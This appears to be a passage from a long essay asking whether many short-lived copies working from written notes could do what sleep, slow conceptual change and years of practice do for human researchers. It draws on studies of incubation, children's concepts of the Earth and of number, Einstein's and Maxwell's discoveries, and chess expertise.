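Many of the sleep experiments use a number puzzle with a shortcut. Each string contains only the digits 1, 4 and 9. The solver starts by comparing the first two digits. If they match, the result is the same digit, and if they differ, it is the third one. The solver then compares that result with the next digit, and so on to the end. For the string 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the seven results are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9, and the last is the answer.

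In every string, the last three results repeat the three before them in reverse order, so the second result is always the answer. Nobody tells the participants this, but anyone who notices can stop after two steps.

In 2004, Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained people on this task and tested them again eight hours later. Some had slept, some had stayed awake at night, and others had stayed awake during the day. According to *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, a 2013 review Wagner wrote with Verleger, Rose and colleagues, sleep tripled the share who found the rule, from a base rate of about 20 per cent.

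Later studies have tried to find out which stage of sleep matters. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021) gave people a rest in the middle of the number task. Those who briefly entered N1, the lightest stage of sleep, did far better than those who stayed awake. Those who went on to N2, a deeper stage, did worst.

Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, predicted the same pattern in a preregistered study and found nearly the opposite. Participants watched clouds of moving dots and learned to press one of two keys depending on the direction of movement. After 350 trials, the colour of the dots also began to indicate the correct key, but participants were not told. Colour was much easier to see than movement in the noisiest clouds, so a sudden jump in accuracy on those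 clouds marked the moment of discovery. The shares who found each hidden rule after a 20-minute nap were as follows.

| Study | Stayed awake | Reached N1 only | Reached N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacaux and colleagues, numbers | 30% | 83% | 14% |
| Löwe and colleagues, dots | 56% | 64% | 86% |

The tasks differ, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the groups were also small. In Löwe and colleagues' study, 24 of the 28 people who reached N2 sleep found the rule, compared with 10 of the 18 who stayed awake. The probability of a gap at least that large by chance is 0.038. If one more person in the waking group had found the rule, the probability would have been 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Neither team could control who fell asleep, and people who fall asleep easily in a laboratory chair may differ from those who don't.

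The evidence that sleep helps is weaker for problems that require seeing the situation in a new way. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) gave 77 people well-known insight puzzles and asked them to work out how magic tricks were done. Neither a break nor daytime sleep increased the number of solutions.

Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026), in *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, looked for changes that might come before a solution. They asked people how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. The answer is that she is playing hopscotch, and in France the last part of the chalk diagram is called "sky". Before and after a 90-minute break, people also rated how closely related the words were in each of 190 pairs, formed from 20 words connected with the riddle.

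After naps that included REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, people saw stronger connections between distantly related words than people who had stayed awake did, and they relied less on the ordinary meaning of "sky". But they weren't better at solving the riddle. Among those who hadn't solved it before the break, 4 of the 20 who stayed awake solved it afterward, compared with 6 of the 64 who slept. With so few solutions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is still a reason not to treat a change in someone's associations as progress on a problem.

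The most direct evidence that the sleeping brain can help solve problems comes from *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders, Osburn and colleagues, 2019). In the evening, 57 people tried a set of puzzles, each with its own background sound. While the participants slept, the researchers quietly replayed the sounds of half the puzzles each person had failed to solve. In the morning, participants solved about 32 per cent of those puzzles and 21 per cent of the other unsolved ones. Each person served as their own comparison, so differences between good and bad sleepers can't explain the result. But the sounds may have helped only by making the details of the puzzles easier to remember, and a tree of short episodes gets that benefit from having the puzzle written down.

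### What a fresh copy would lack

All these experiments compare people who take one kind of break with people who take another kind or none. For short episodes, the useful comparison would be between a person who returns to a problem and a newcomer who has only that person's notes. None of the studies above made this comparison, so any answer has to rest on explanations of why breaks help, and psychologists still disagree about those.

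A break may help by letting a wrong approach fade. Someone who has spent twenty minutes opening one link on each chain keeps thinking of that approach, but thinks of it less four hours later. This would explain why an easy task can be better than rest, since a person with nothing to do may keep thinking about the same bad idea. It also fits research summarised in *Escaping mental fixation*, which found that people who are better at suppressing unwanted memories do better on word puzzles that suggest wrong answers.

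The timing of insights in the number task fits too. In the experiment by Lacaux and colleagues, people who found the rule did so on average 94 trials after the rest period. At about 13 seconds per trial, they had been back at work for some twenty minutes, so they hadn't woken up with the answer. Löwe and colleagues suggest that sleep may weaken what people have just learned and let them begin again with a "clean slate".

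If a break helps only by letting a person forget a wrong approach, a fresh copy should do at least as well as a rested person, because it never had that approach in mind. It is also available immediately. If 20 per cent of newcomers solve a puzzle in one episode, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

That figure assumes the ten copies are independent, but copies of one person may not be. If a habit formed years earlier makes this person open one link on each chain, all ten copies may start that way. Notes can also spread the mistake. A developer who accepted this explanation would give some copies only the original problem, and perhaps model the copies on several different people.

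A fresh copy also has to repeat the preparation. Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more after longer preparation, perhaps because people had more bad habits to lose or because they had understood more of the problem. Someone who loses only the bad approach during a break keeps that understanding, which a newcomer lacks. The newcomer can catch up in a few minutes on the necklace problem, but is in the same position as the alchemists on a problem that takes days to understand.

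Breaks may also help because people are tired, or because they keep thinking about the problem when they are supposed to be doing something else. In either case, the tree would lose nothing by going without breaks, because its copies start rested and a few more episodes can replace any thinking Poincaré did on the omnibus.

Time away from a problem can also expose a person to chance hints. Someone stuck on a riddle about the sky might go for a walk, see a child playing hopscotch and suddenly understand the answer. To imitate this, a tree could keep a list of open problems, and its copies could look for anything relevant while they read. If the list has 1,000 problems of 50 words each, reading it all at 250 words a minute takes 200 minutes, but an episode lasts only fifteen. Each copy could instead be given ten problems, which take two minutes to read, and 100 copies reading the same article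 could check it against the whole list.

This ought to work well when the hint resembles the written description of the problem. When it doesn't, a reader who learned of the problem two minutes ago would miss much that Byrnes's colleague in the meeting would notice. Using many readers makes up for the rarity of lucky encounters, but only partly for each reader's unfamiliarity with the problem.

Poincaré's own explanation, that the mind keeps working on the problem without our noticing, would be the most serious problem for short episodes. Gilhooly prefers it to both forgetting and occasional conscious thought, partly because a break can help even immediately after people first see a problem, before they have had time to get stuck on a wrong approach. He cites an analysis of 92 studies of decisions, which found that such immediate breaks had an average benefit of 0.22 standard deviations.

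That evidence is shakier than the number of studies suggests. A large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no advantage of unconscious thought for decisions. In a commentary on Gilhooly's article, Yuan and Shen (2016) accept unconscious work as an important explanation for divergent thinking and add their own account. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (2026) goes further and argues that a break allows an analytic, goal-directed unconscious search. Most of the results that favour this view also fit more modest ones. In *Creativity*, Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014) reviewed the field looking for signs of unconscious work, and acknowledged that the known influences on incubation don't settle whether such work occurs or whether distraction merely brings relaxation, forgetting or a change of approach.

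Forgetting alone is a harder explanation for why the replayed sounds helped, because a reminder of an unsolved puzzle might be expected to bring back the wrong approach too. Sanders and Beeman (2021), in *Sleep and incubation*, used replay to study forgetting and unconscious processing together. Bieth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which replay helped more with puzzles that had trapped people in a wrong approach than with others. This is some evidence that sleep can act on a particular problem, but it does not show whether the brain searches for a solution or only stores the problem in a more useful form.

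If it does either, ending an episode and discarding its state loses something valuable. Saving the state wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't change while it is stored. A developer can save everything a language model has computed during a conversation and reload it in the morning, but it will be the same as it was the night before. The tree would have to replace the unconscious work with conscious steps. That seems easy for the hopscotch riddle, since one copy could list everything people call "sky" and others could check whether a stone might land there. It would be much harder if the search depended on associations that the person can't list.

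Training between episodes might do better. Löwe and colleagues compare sleep with regularisation, a machine learning technique that shrinks a network's weights so that it doesn't fit its training examples too closely. In their earlier simulations, networks trained with regularisation and some added noise sometimes switched suddenly to a better strategy, much as people do. They say nobody yet knows whether the brain weakens connections in this way during the kind of sleep they studied. If it does, incubation would involve a change in weights that a frozen model can't make, but that distillation could in principle supply.

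### One night and ten years

Nearly all the breaks in these experiments last from a few minutes to a single night, and ordinary volunteers can solve the problems with what they already know. Mark Beeman, one of the researchers behind the replayed sounds, said in Northwestern University's *Have a vexing problem?* (2019) that however much he sleeps, "I'm not going to suddenly figure out black holes", because he lacks the background knowledge. Poincaré had spent years acquiring the knowledge he needed for his problem before he got on the omnibus.

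The evidence is about pauses in solving a problem, while the dispute about slow change is mostly about how someone becomes able to understand the problem. Finding a strong incubation effect, or none, therefore wouldn't show whether understanding has to grow over years. Even when sleep doesn't help someone solve a riddle, it helps new memories last, and a student has to remember earlier material to get through a textbook.

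Small effects could also add up over a career without appearing in any of these studies. Suppose each night's sleep improved a researcher's grasp of a subject by 0.1 per cent, and the gains compounded. An experiment with 57 people and one night would not detect the effect, but after ten years the researcher's grasp would have improved by a factor of 1.001³⁶⁵⁰, or about 38. The gains might just as well stop within a week, as they would if each night only cleared away the previous day's mistakes.

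## Whether new concepts must be built inside one mind

The volunteers in the sleep experiments already had every idea they needed for their puzzles, but a student or scientist sometimes lacks the idea itself. Someone who learns that gold melts at 1,064 °C adds a fact about gold in words she already understands. If she hears that gold is the element with atomic number 79 but has no notion of an element or an atomic number, she can only repeat the sentence. The psychologist Carey (2011) points out in *Precis of the origin of concepts* that nobody is born with the concepts in that definition. Conceptual change is learning that alters the concepts a person thinks with, rather than only adding facts stated in the old ones.

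People working in short episodes can easily pass facts to one another in writing. If they can pass on new concepts just as easily, a tree of episodes can develop a science the way a company develops a product. But if each person must spend weeks rebuilding a concept before using it, no one in the tree will be able to use it within a short episode, even if someone has written it down.

### A round Earth with an edge

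Children's ideas about the shape of the Earth are the standard example. In *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) interviewed 60 children at a school in Urbana, Illinois, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades, whose average ages were nearly 7, nearly 10 and 11. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and drew on a list of 48 questions. The interviewers asked for facts, such as the Earth's shape, and for drawings. They also posed problems the children had probably never met, such as whether someone who walked for many days would reach the edge.

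*Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy* (Vosniadou, 1989) reported early results in which all but one of the first-graders called the Earth round or a circle. Yet 60 per cent said it had an edge. Thirty per cent thought a man standing at the bottom of the Earth would fall off, and 75 per cent thought a ball he dropped would fall off. Half said the Earth moves, but only 20 per cent used its movement to explain day and night.

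Vosniadou and Brewer argued that most of these contradictions disappear if the child consistently pictures the Earth as something other than a sphere. Some children believed in two Earths, a flat one where people live and a round one up in the sky. Others put people on flat ground deep inside a hollow ball, or flattened the ball at the top and bottom so that people could stand there. These "synthetic" models combine what adults say with the child's existing beliefs that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. The child with two Earths keeps both beliefs, while the child with the hollow ball has accepted that the Earth needs no support but still thinks that people do. Vosniadou and Brewer (1994) reported in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* that most of the first-graders, about half of the third-graders and somewhat fewer than half of the fifth-graders had such a model.

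Adults had told these children the right sentence, but the children fitted it into the concepts they already had and pictured two Earths. Someone reading a note from an earlier episode could misunderstand it in the same way, even if they copied it and answered simple questions about it correctly.

The interviews have serious critics, though. In *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) gave the original test to 44 astronomers in Paris and Toulouse. Even when the researchers counted only each astronomer's most scientific answers, fewer than half were classified as having a coherent scientific model of the Earth. The astronomers found many of the questions confusing. A group of six- and seven-year-olds who had taken a clearer version, which asked them to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship, gave more scientific answers than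 the astronomers did.

Nobes and colleagues think young children have scattered pieces of knowledge rather than a theory of a hollow or double Earth. They also cite studies in which children who could point to a globe or choose between pictures showed very little sign of flat-Earth thinking. This weakens the case for elaborate private theories. It also weakens the evidence for a gap between reciting and understanding, since "edge" was one of the words that adults found ambiguous, although ambiguity seems to explain the answers about the falling ball less well. The globe supports the case for short episodes, because it is a kind of external record, and children who had one in front of them could apparently reason about a shape they struggled to describe without it.

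### Why old ideas hold out

College students have similar trouble with harder ideas. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues proposed that people replace a central concept only when they are dissatisfied with it and the new one makes sense to them, seems plausible, and promises to be useful beyond the problem at hand.

They illustrated this with interviews about special relativity, in which two clocks that move relative to each other can disagree without either being wrong. When given the problem, one student in an introductory course asked, "Time only goes at one rate, right?" She then read an explanation deriving the result, but still wouldn't say that the idea of absolute time was false. Later she compared the clock readings to potential energy, whose value depends on where the zero is set, which let her keep believing in a single universal time.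 A tutor on the same course accepted that moving rods measure shorter, but treated the shortening as a matter of perception. He thought that a person at rest beside the rod had slightly more right to say how long it really was.

Another comparison from these interviews is relevant to written notes. A physics instructor who had never taught relativity and a student read the same explanation of how to synchronise distant clocks. Afterwards, the student repeated it fluently, almost step by step, but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. The instructor remembered less of it and would have scored lower on a test of accurate recall. He said he had been trying to sort out his own ideas and had taken from the text only what would help with that.

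Posner and colleagues concluded that such changes are gradual, with many false starts and reversals. They noted that physicists spend four to six years of education acquiring the standards by which they judge theories, and doubted that an introductory course could teach them.

Michelene Chi, a cognitive psychologist, attributes the difficulty to the category in which a learner has placed a concept. Many students treat electric current or heat as a substance that a battery or a stove contains and hands over, while physicists treat both as processes in which vast numbers of particles interact. More facts about current don't help a student who interprets them all as facts about a substance. Moving the concept to the right category can be quick if she already has that category, but otherwise she has to build it first. Chi and James Slotta tested this by teaching students about processes of this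 kind before they read a text on electricity. These students understood current better afterwards than others who read the same text without the preparation.

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, thinks beginners have a great many small intuitions, and doubts that they have a mistaken theory to give up. Examples of these intuitions are that more effort produces more effect and that being closer to a source makes its influence stronger. The second works for a campfire but fails for the seasons, which many people wrongly explain by the Earth's distance from the sun. diSessa (2002) describes an expert's concept as a large system of such intuitions, changed and combined in complicated ways. Learning physics would then mean finding out, case by case, where each intuition applies. This resembles Byrnes's account of the programmer whose mental routines activate when a rule may have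 an exception.

The disagreement affects what a written record could do. If people change their concepts because they see good reasons to, someone can write the reasons down. If they lack a category, a short lesson on it may be enough, provided somebody knows which category is missing. On diSessa's account, the lesson would have to cover a very large number of cases, and working through them looks much more like slow change. *Beyond Evidence-Based* makes a related objection to theories like Posner's. It treats concepts as tools that people keep or drop depending on how useful they find them, so written evidence would do little until the reader had used the new concept.

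### How a child learns what "five" means

The most detailed account of a new concept forming in one mind concerns whole numbers. *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2004) begins with what babies can do before they have words. One mental system estimates quantities and tells them apart by their ratio, so seven-month-olds notice the difference between 8 dots and 16, or between 16 and 32, but not between 8 and 12. This system can't represent exactly fifteen. A second system keeps a separate mental symbol for each object and handles no more than three. Babies who see three objects go into a box reach in until they have taken out all three, but if they see four go in, they may take out one and stop looking.

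Neither system contains the number five. Carey's explanation of how a child gets from there to counting goes roughly as follows.

1. At about two, the child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" in order, as she might learn "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". The words are placeholders, with an order but no meaning.
2. She learns that "one" means a single thing, much as she learns the word "a". If someone asks her for two pennies or for five, she grabs a handful, and it's no bigger for five than for two.
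3. Six to nine months later she learns "two" and, after some more months, "three", with help from the system that tracks up to three objects.
4. She notices a parallel between the list and the sets. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one object.
5. She generalises. If a word on the list stands for n things, the next word stands for n + 1. "Five" now means one more than four, which is one more than three.

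Carey calls this bootstrapping, because the child ends up with a more powerful set of concepts than she started with. It takes about a year and a half from the first recitation, and it changes what the child does. Suppose an adult asks for four toys, the child hands over five, and the adult asks her to count and correct the set. A child who understands counting takes one away, but a child who knows only "one", "two" and "three" almost always adds more, even when she has just counted to five.

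Carey's account partly supports each side of the dispute about short episodes. Other people worked out the list of words over centuries, and the child can store it long before she understands it, just as a tree could store a formula that none of its members understands. But telling her what the words mean doesn't help much, because children, Carey writes, often can't understand what adults tell them when they lack the concepts behind the words. Someone has to see the parallel between the list and the sets, which requires having both in one mind.

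A year and a half may also include fairly little practice. A child who practises with numbers for ten minutes a day spends about 90 hours on them in that time. The delay shows that one conversation isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether she needed the full year and a half or only 90 hours of practice.

### The twin who counts in a circle

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, argue that the generalisation in the last step can't give a child the natural numbers. They imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the number words up to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and have concluded that the next word always means one more thing. Fran then learns the ordinary list, but Jan learns one that starts again after "nine", so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for both eleven and twenty-one.

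Jan follows the rule as strictly as Fran does, moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But Jan's system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. The rule works for Fran because her list never ends or repeats, which she must have learned separately. So, according to Rips and colleagues, the rule presupposes the structure it was supposed to explain.

In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (Carey, 2008), Carey replied that learning to count gives a child only a finite part of the natural numbers, and that several more episodes of bootstrapping follow. Later experiments fit this account better than a single leap. In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested 84 children who could count out sets correctly, and found that they often didn't know which of two numbers on their own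 count list was larger. According to *Starting small*, most American children can count a set by three and a half, but a general grasp of the rule that one more object means one more word emerges only at around six. Before that, children know the rule for some numbers and not for others.

Piantadosi (2012) describes a computer model that learns number words by searching for a short program, built from simple operations on sets, that fits the examples it has seen. As examples accumulate, the model passes through stages like a child's, knowing "one", then "two", then "three", before it jumps to a program that counts. With different examples it can learn a circular system like Jan's. But the model starts with the ability to build programs that call themselves, which is a large part of what counting requires. It therefore shows how a learner could assemble the concept from parts it already has,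 but doesn't explain where those parts come from. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also doubts Carey's account and looks for other ways language and symbols might help.

If a new concept is a short program built from old operations, someone can write it down, and the hard part is finding it. Many copies could divide up that search. But if the operations have to change, as Carey believes, no number of copies will reach the new concept by searching combinations of the old ones. The way children learn number words doesn't settle this, because every child who learned to count did so among adults who already could.

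### How far a lesson gets

Even people who have learned a scientific concept keep some of the intuitive one they had before. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge as quickly as possible whether 200 statements were true, in ten subjects from astronomy to genetics. The statement that the moon goes round the Earth fits both intuition and science, while the statement that the Earth goes round the sun fits only science. The students were slower and less accurate on statements where intuition and science conflicted, although most had learned the relevant science years before. Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington later found the same delay in people in their sixties, and even in professional scientists.

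People who spent years acquiring a concept may still have to suppress an older one each time they use the new one. A model trained on experts' hurried answers would learn more of the older ideas than the experts would endorse if they had a minute to think.

Short lessons can still correct particular mistakes. A refutation text states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. A 2022 meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and Aaron Kucera, covering 44 comparisons and 3,869 readers, found that such texts improved learning by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. At that effect size, a random reader of a refutation text would outscore a random reader of another text about 61 per cent of the time. A 1993 meta-analysis by Barbara Guzzetti and colleagues also found that refutation helped. This is a useful gain for a few minutes' reading, and a tree could easily add such warnings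 to its notes. But whoever writes them must know both the right idea and the usual mistake, and giving up one false belief is a smaller change than learning to think in terms of curved spacetime.

Results with the round Earth are more encouraging. Ohlsson, Moher and Johnson used virtual reality to teach second-graders the idea of a round world in another setting, where it didn't conflict with their beliefs about the ground under their feet, and then helped them apply it to the Earth. The children improved a good deal, and the gain lasted for the four months of the study. Sneider and Ohadi (1998), in *Unraveling Students' Misconceptions about the Earth's Shape and Gravity*, reported progress among 539 students in 18 classrooms after lessons built on discussion, observation of the sky and physical models. Their main experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from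 taking the same test again. Still, most children seem to acquire by the end of primary school an idea that took astronomers centuries to establish, and a well-designed lesson can help them learn it earlier.

### The equation Einstein had already written down

Someone making a discovery has no teacher who knows where they should end up. Albert Einstein's work on gravity is unusually easy to follow because one of his notebooks from the middle of that work survives.

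It began in 1907, when Einstein was a clerk at the patent office in Bern and realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. He took this to mean that gravity and acceleration were in some sense the same thing. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity must affect the geometry of space and time. In special relativity, the separation ds between two nearby events is given by

ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz².

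In the new theory, ten quantities that vary from place to place, written g, replace the fixed coefficients 1 and −1. Einstein needed an equation for how matter determines the g's, but he didn't know the necessary mathematics. He asked Marcel Grossmann for help, a friend from his student days who had become a professor of geometry in Zurich. Grossmann found the mathematics in work that Bernhard Riemann and others had done decades earlier.

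Einstein's Zurich notebook, from the winter of 1912–13, has Grossmann's name beside Riemann's formula for curvature. On the following pages Einstein tried out equations built from the formula, and one was very close to the equation he published three years later. He rejected it, partly because he thought it failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory. That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated that this theory would make Mercury's orbit turn by an extra 18 seconds of arc per century, compared with the 43 that Newton's theory leaves unexplained.

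Einstein defended the theory for two more years and even argued that equations of the kind he had rejected were impossible. In November 1915 he went back to them. On the 18th he used the method he had worked out with Besso to show that the new theory gave the right figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit, and on the 25th he presented the final equation.

Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that he had succeeded by changing which quantity he treated as the gravitational field. He had been using a single rate of change of the g's, a choice he now called a "fateful prejudice", and he replaced it with a particular sum of three such rates. Mathematicians had known that sum since 1869, and it was already in his notebook. John Norton, one of the historians who deciphered the notebook, suspects that another mistake, about what coordinates mean, was at least as important.

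Much of this discovery was on paper or in other people's heads. Riemann and his successors supplied the geometry, Grossmann knew where to find it, and Besso shared the calculation. But the written record did not include a correct judgement of what the equation meant. Someone who picked up the notebook in 1913 would have found the equation along with Einstein's reasons for rejecting it, and might well have rejected it too. Someone given only the problem might have done better, like the fresh copies in the necklace puzzle who had never tried to open one link on each chain.

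David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, heard Einstein lecture in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. On 20 November he presented a theory of gravity closely related to Einstein's, although surviving printer's proofs show that he revised it before publication. A few lectures had brought him close to the front of the field, but he had already spent thirty years on mathematics. Einstein had spent two years on the wrong theory, but historians such as Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that the mathematical methods he developed for it in 1914 helped him find his way back to the right one.

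### Maxwell's idle wheels

Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists reason, has reconstructed the thinking behind the series of papers in which James Clerk Maxwell developed his theory of electricity and magnetism. Maxwell started from Michael Faraday's idea that lines of force fill the space around a magnet. In 1861 he imagined that space as a fluid full of tiny vortices spinning around the lines. Neighbouring vortices that turn in the same direction would rub against each other, because their edges move in opposite directions where they touch. Engineers avoid this in machines by putting an idle wheel between two gears, and Maxwell similarly put small rolling particles between the vortices. When he worked out how the particles would move, he found that they behaved like an electric current.

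At his house in the Scottish countryside that summer, Maxwell made the vortices in his model elastic. An elastic medium can carry waves, and he calculated their speed from electrical measurements as 193,088 miles per second. His best figure for light was 195,647, just over one per cent higher. He wrote to a colleague that he had worked out the equations before he had any idea how close the two speeds were. A few years later he published the theory without the mechanical model of vortices and wheels.

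In Nersessian's account, Maxwell formed the new concept of a field by repeatedly repairing his model where the mechanics and the electricity didn't fit, so the model was neither an ordinary machine nor a description of electricity. Carey cites Nersessian's work as a study of the same kind of bootstrapping she sees in children. Maxwell drew the vortices on paper, with instructions for setting them in motion, but readers had to imagine the motion. Anyone could have checked whether the particles rolled as he claimed. It is harder to see who would have thought of making the vortices elastic in a tree of people with fifteen minutes each, since that meant seeing a defect in the whole model.

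Oliver Heaviside's study of Maxwell's theory after Maxwell died in 1879 is a fair test of how much Maxwell had managed to write down. Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who had left school at sixteen, set out to learn the theory from Maxwell's *Treatise* of 1873. By his own account, he needed several years to understand as much of it as he could. He then rewrote it in his own way, and in the 1880s he replaced a system that Maxwell had once set out as twenty equations with the four that physics students learn now. So one man could acquire the concept from the written record, without the author to question, and his years of work let everyone after him learn it much faster.

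### From eight years to one term

General relativity is now a university course. Suppose that Einstein spent the equivalent of four working years, or 8,000 hours, on the theory between 1907 and 1915, and that a student who knows the necessary mathematics needs 200 hours of lectures, reading and exercises. She would then learn it 40 times as fast as he found it. This is the ratio r from the story of the alchemists, and it is the best evidence that writing can carry a concept from one mind to another. The course can leave out most of what Einstein went through, including the theory of 1913.

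But 200 hours is far longer than an episode. In the alchemists' formula, people who live for one eight-hour working day can accumulate at most 40 × 8 = 320 hours of research, a twenty-fifth of what Einstein needed. To match him, each would have to live for at least 200 hours, not counting the several years most students take to learn the mathematics. Better textbooks raise the ratio above 40, but it would have to reach 1,000 for people with a day each to produce general relativity. That would mean teaching the theory in a day, and Christiano's textbook puzzle starts from the suspicion that nobody can.

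The formula assumes that each person must master everything before adding to it, but the history shows that people don't have to. Grossmann found Riemann's formula without needing to share Einstein's physical ideas. Dividing the work succeeded for the parts that someone could ask for by name. It helped less with judging that the physics and the mathematics belonged together. Einstein had to learn much of Grossmann's mathematics before he could make that judgement, first wrongly and then correctly. This is only one case, and a larger group that tested every equation in the notebook against Newton's law might have caught the error within weeks. Checking a proposed equation is far easier to divide among people than forming the idea that gravity is geometry.

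Copies of a model trained on modern textbooks wouldn't each need the 200 hours for general relativity. They might still need that time for a concept missing from their training, such as linear algebra in Byrnes's thought experiment.

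## What years of practice store

A student who finishes the 200-hour course in general relativity has the concepts, but a physicist who has used them for twenty years still sees more in a page of equations. Psychologists have studied this kind of difference mostly in chess, where ratings measure each player's skill. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, found that masters consider about as many possible moves as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, but they think of good moves straight away, while weaker players spend their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

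### Five seconds at a chessboard

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

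So the master's general memory was no better than anyone else's. Chase and Simon concluded that he saw the board in chunks, familiar patterns that he stored and recognised as single units. They treated any pause of more than two seconds between pieces as a boundary between chunks. Over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three types: chains of pawns, the usual arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

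On their account, a player takes about two seconds to recognise a chunk and put a label for it in short-term memory, which can hold only a few labels. The chunk itself stays in long-term memory, and the player can read off each of its pieces in a fraction of a second. A beginner has stored few chunks and needs a new label for every piece or two. The master can judge quickly only because he stored his chunks long before, in a slow process.

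The experiment had only three participants, but de Groot had found much the same, and the main result has held up, though later studies found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. According to PsyPost's *pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*, beginners also remember real positions better than nonsensical ones, which suggests that people start storing patterns early.

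Chase and Simon expected all three players to recall the same number of chunks and the master's chunks to be larger, but the master recalled nearly eight per position and the beginner about five. Simon and Fernand Gobet later proposed template theory, which Campitelli and Gobet summarise in *The Role of Practice in Chess*. Unlike a chunk, which is fixed, a template has a fixed core and places for details that vary. A master who recognises the kind of opening a game came from gets most of the position at once and only has to note details such as where the rooks have gone. The patterns are also linked to possible actions, so recognising one can bring a move to mind. In later experiments on a computer screen, masters put back as many as 15 pieces as a single chunk.

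Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed another theory, long-term working memory, in 1995. It holds that experts can store what they have just read or heard directly in long-term memory, attached to cues that help them find it again. In an early experiment by Ericsson and his colleagues, a college student took more than 200 hours of training to go from repeating 7 random digits to repeating 79 (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, 2020). He was a runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

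These theories affect how much anyone can do in an episode. A person can read only a few thousand words in fifteen minutes, but how much they take in depends on what they have already stored. A chess position that a beginner sees as 25 separate facts may be three or four familiar arrangements to a master. An expert can therefore tell another expert a great deal in a short note that a newcomer might need pages of explanation to understand as well.

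### Ramps, springs and the laws behind them

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) compared how beginners and experts see physics problems. They gave 24 textbook problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, and asked them to group the problems, without pencil and paper, by how they would solve them.

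Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the piles had little in common. The undergraduates sorted the problems by what they described. All eight grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on a ramp. The PhD students sorted the problems by the law needed to solve them. Six of the eight grouped two problems that looked quite different, because both called for conservation of energy.

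The PhD students took 45 seconds per problem, while the undergraduates took 30. This suggests that experts don't always see the answer immediately, though 45 seconds is still a small part of a fifteen-minute episode.

For a second test, Chi and her colleagues wrote problems in which the objects didn't indicate which law to use. Two of the problems differed only in the final question, which changed the law needed. A beginner again sorted by objects. He also put two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's groups matched the researchers' analysis for all but one of the 20 problems. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted partly by law, but made separate piles for force problems with different objects.

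Chi and colleagues report these results for individuals, so the results illustrate the stages more than they prove them. Still, the beginner knew the phrase "conservation of energy" and had completed a course that used the principle, but could not tell when it applied.

### Fifty thousand patterns

If mastery consists largely of stored patterns, it should be possible to estimate how long it takes to acquire them. In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that rebuilt chess positions by recognising chunks. They estimated from its performance that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* supports the usual figure of about 50,000 and compares it with the number of words an educated person knows.

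Dennis Holding, a critic of the theory, argued that a master could manage with far fewer patterns if the same pattern counted as one wherever it appeared on the board. But people recall mirror images of positions less well than the originals. This suggests that a chunk is a particular set of pieces on particular squares, so a player has to learn the left-hand and right-hand versions separately.

Simon estimated from memory experiments that storing one new chunk takes roughly five to ten seconds. A player presumably also has to see the pattern several more times, relearn it after forgetting it, and learn how to respond to it. If this takes ten one-minute encounters per pattern, the totals are as follows.

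| Patterns | At 10 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1,667 hours |
| 50,000 | 139 hours | 8,333 hours |
| 100,000 | 278 hours | 16,667 hours |

Campitelli and Gobet asked 104 chess players in Buenos Aires how many hours a week they had studied and played in each year of their lives. In another analysis of the same survey, 34 players had put in about 11,000 hours on average by the time they reached master level. That is about 13 minutes for each of 50,000 patterns.

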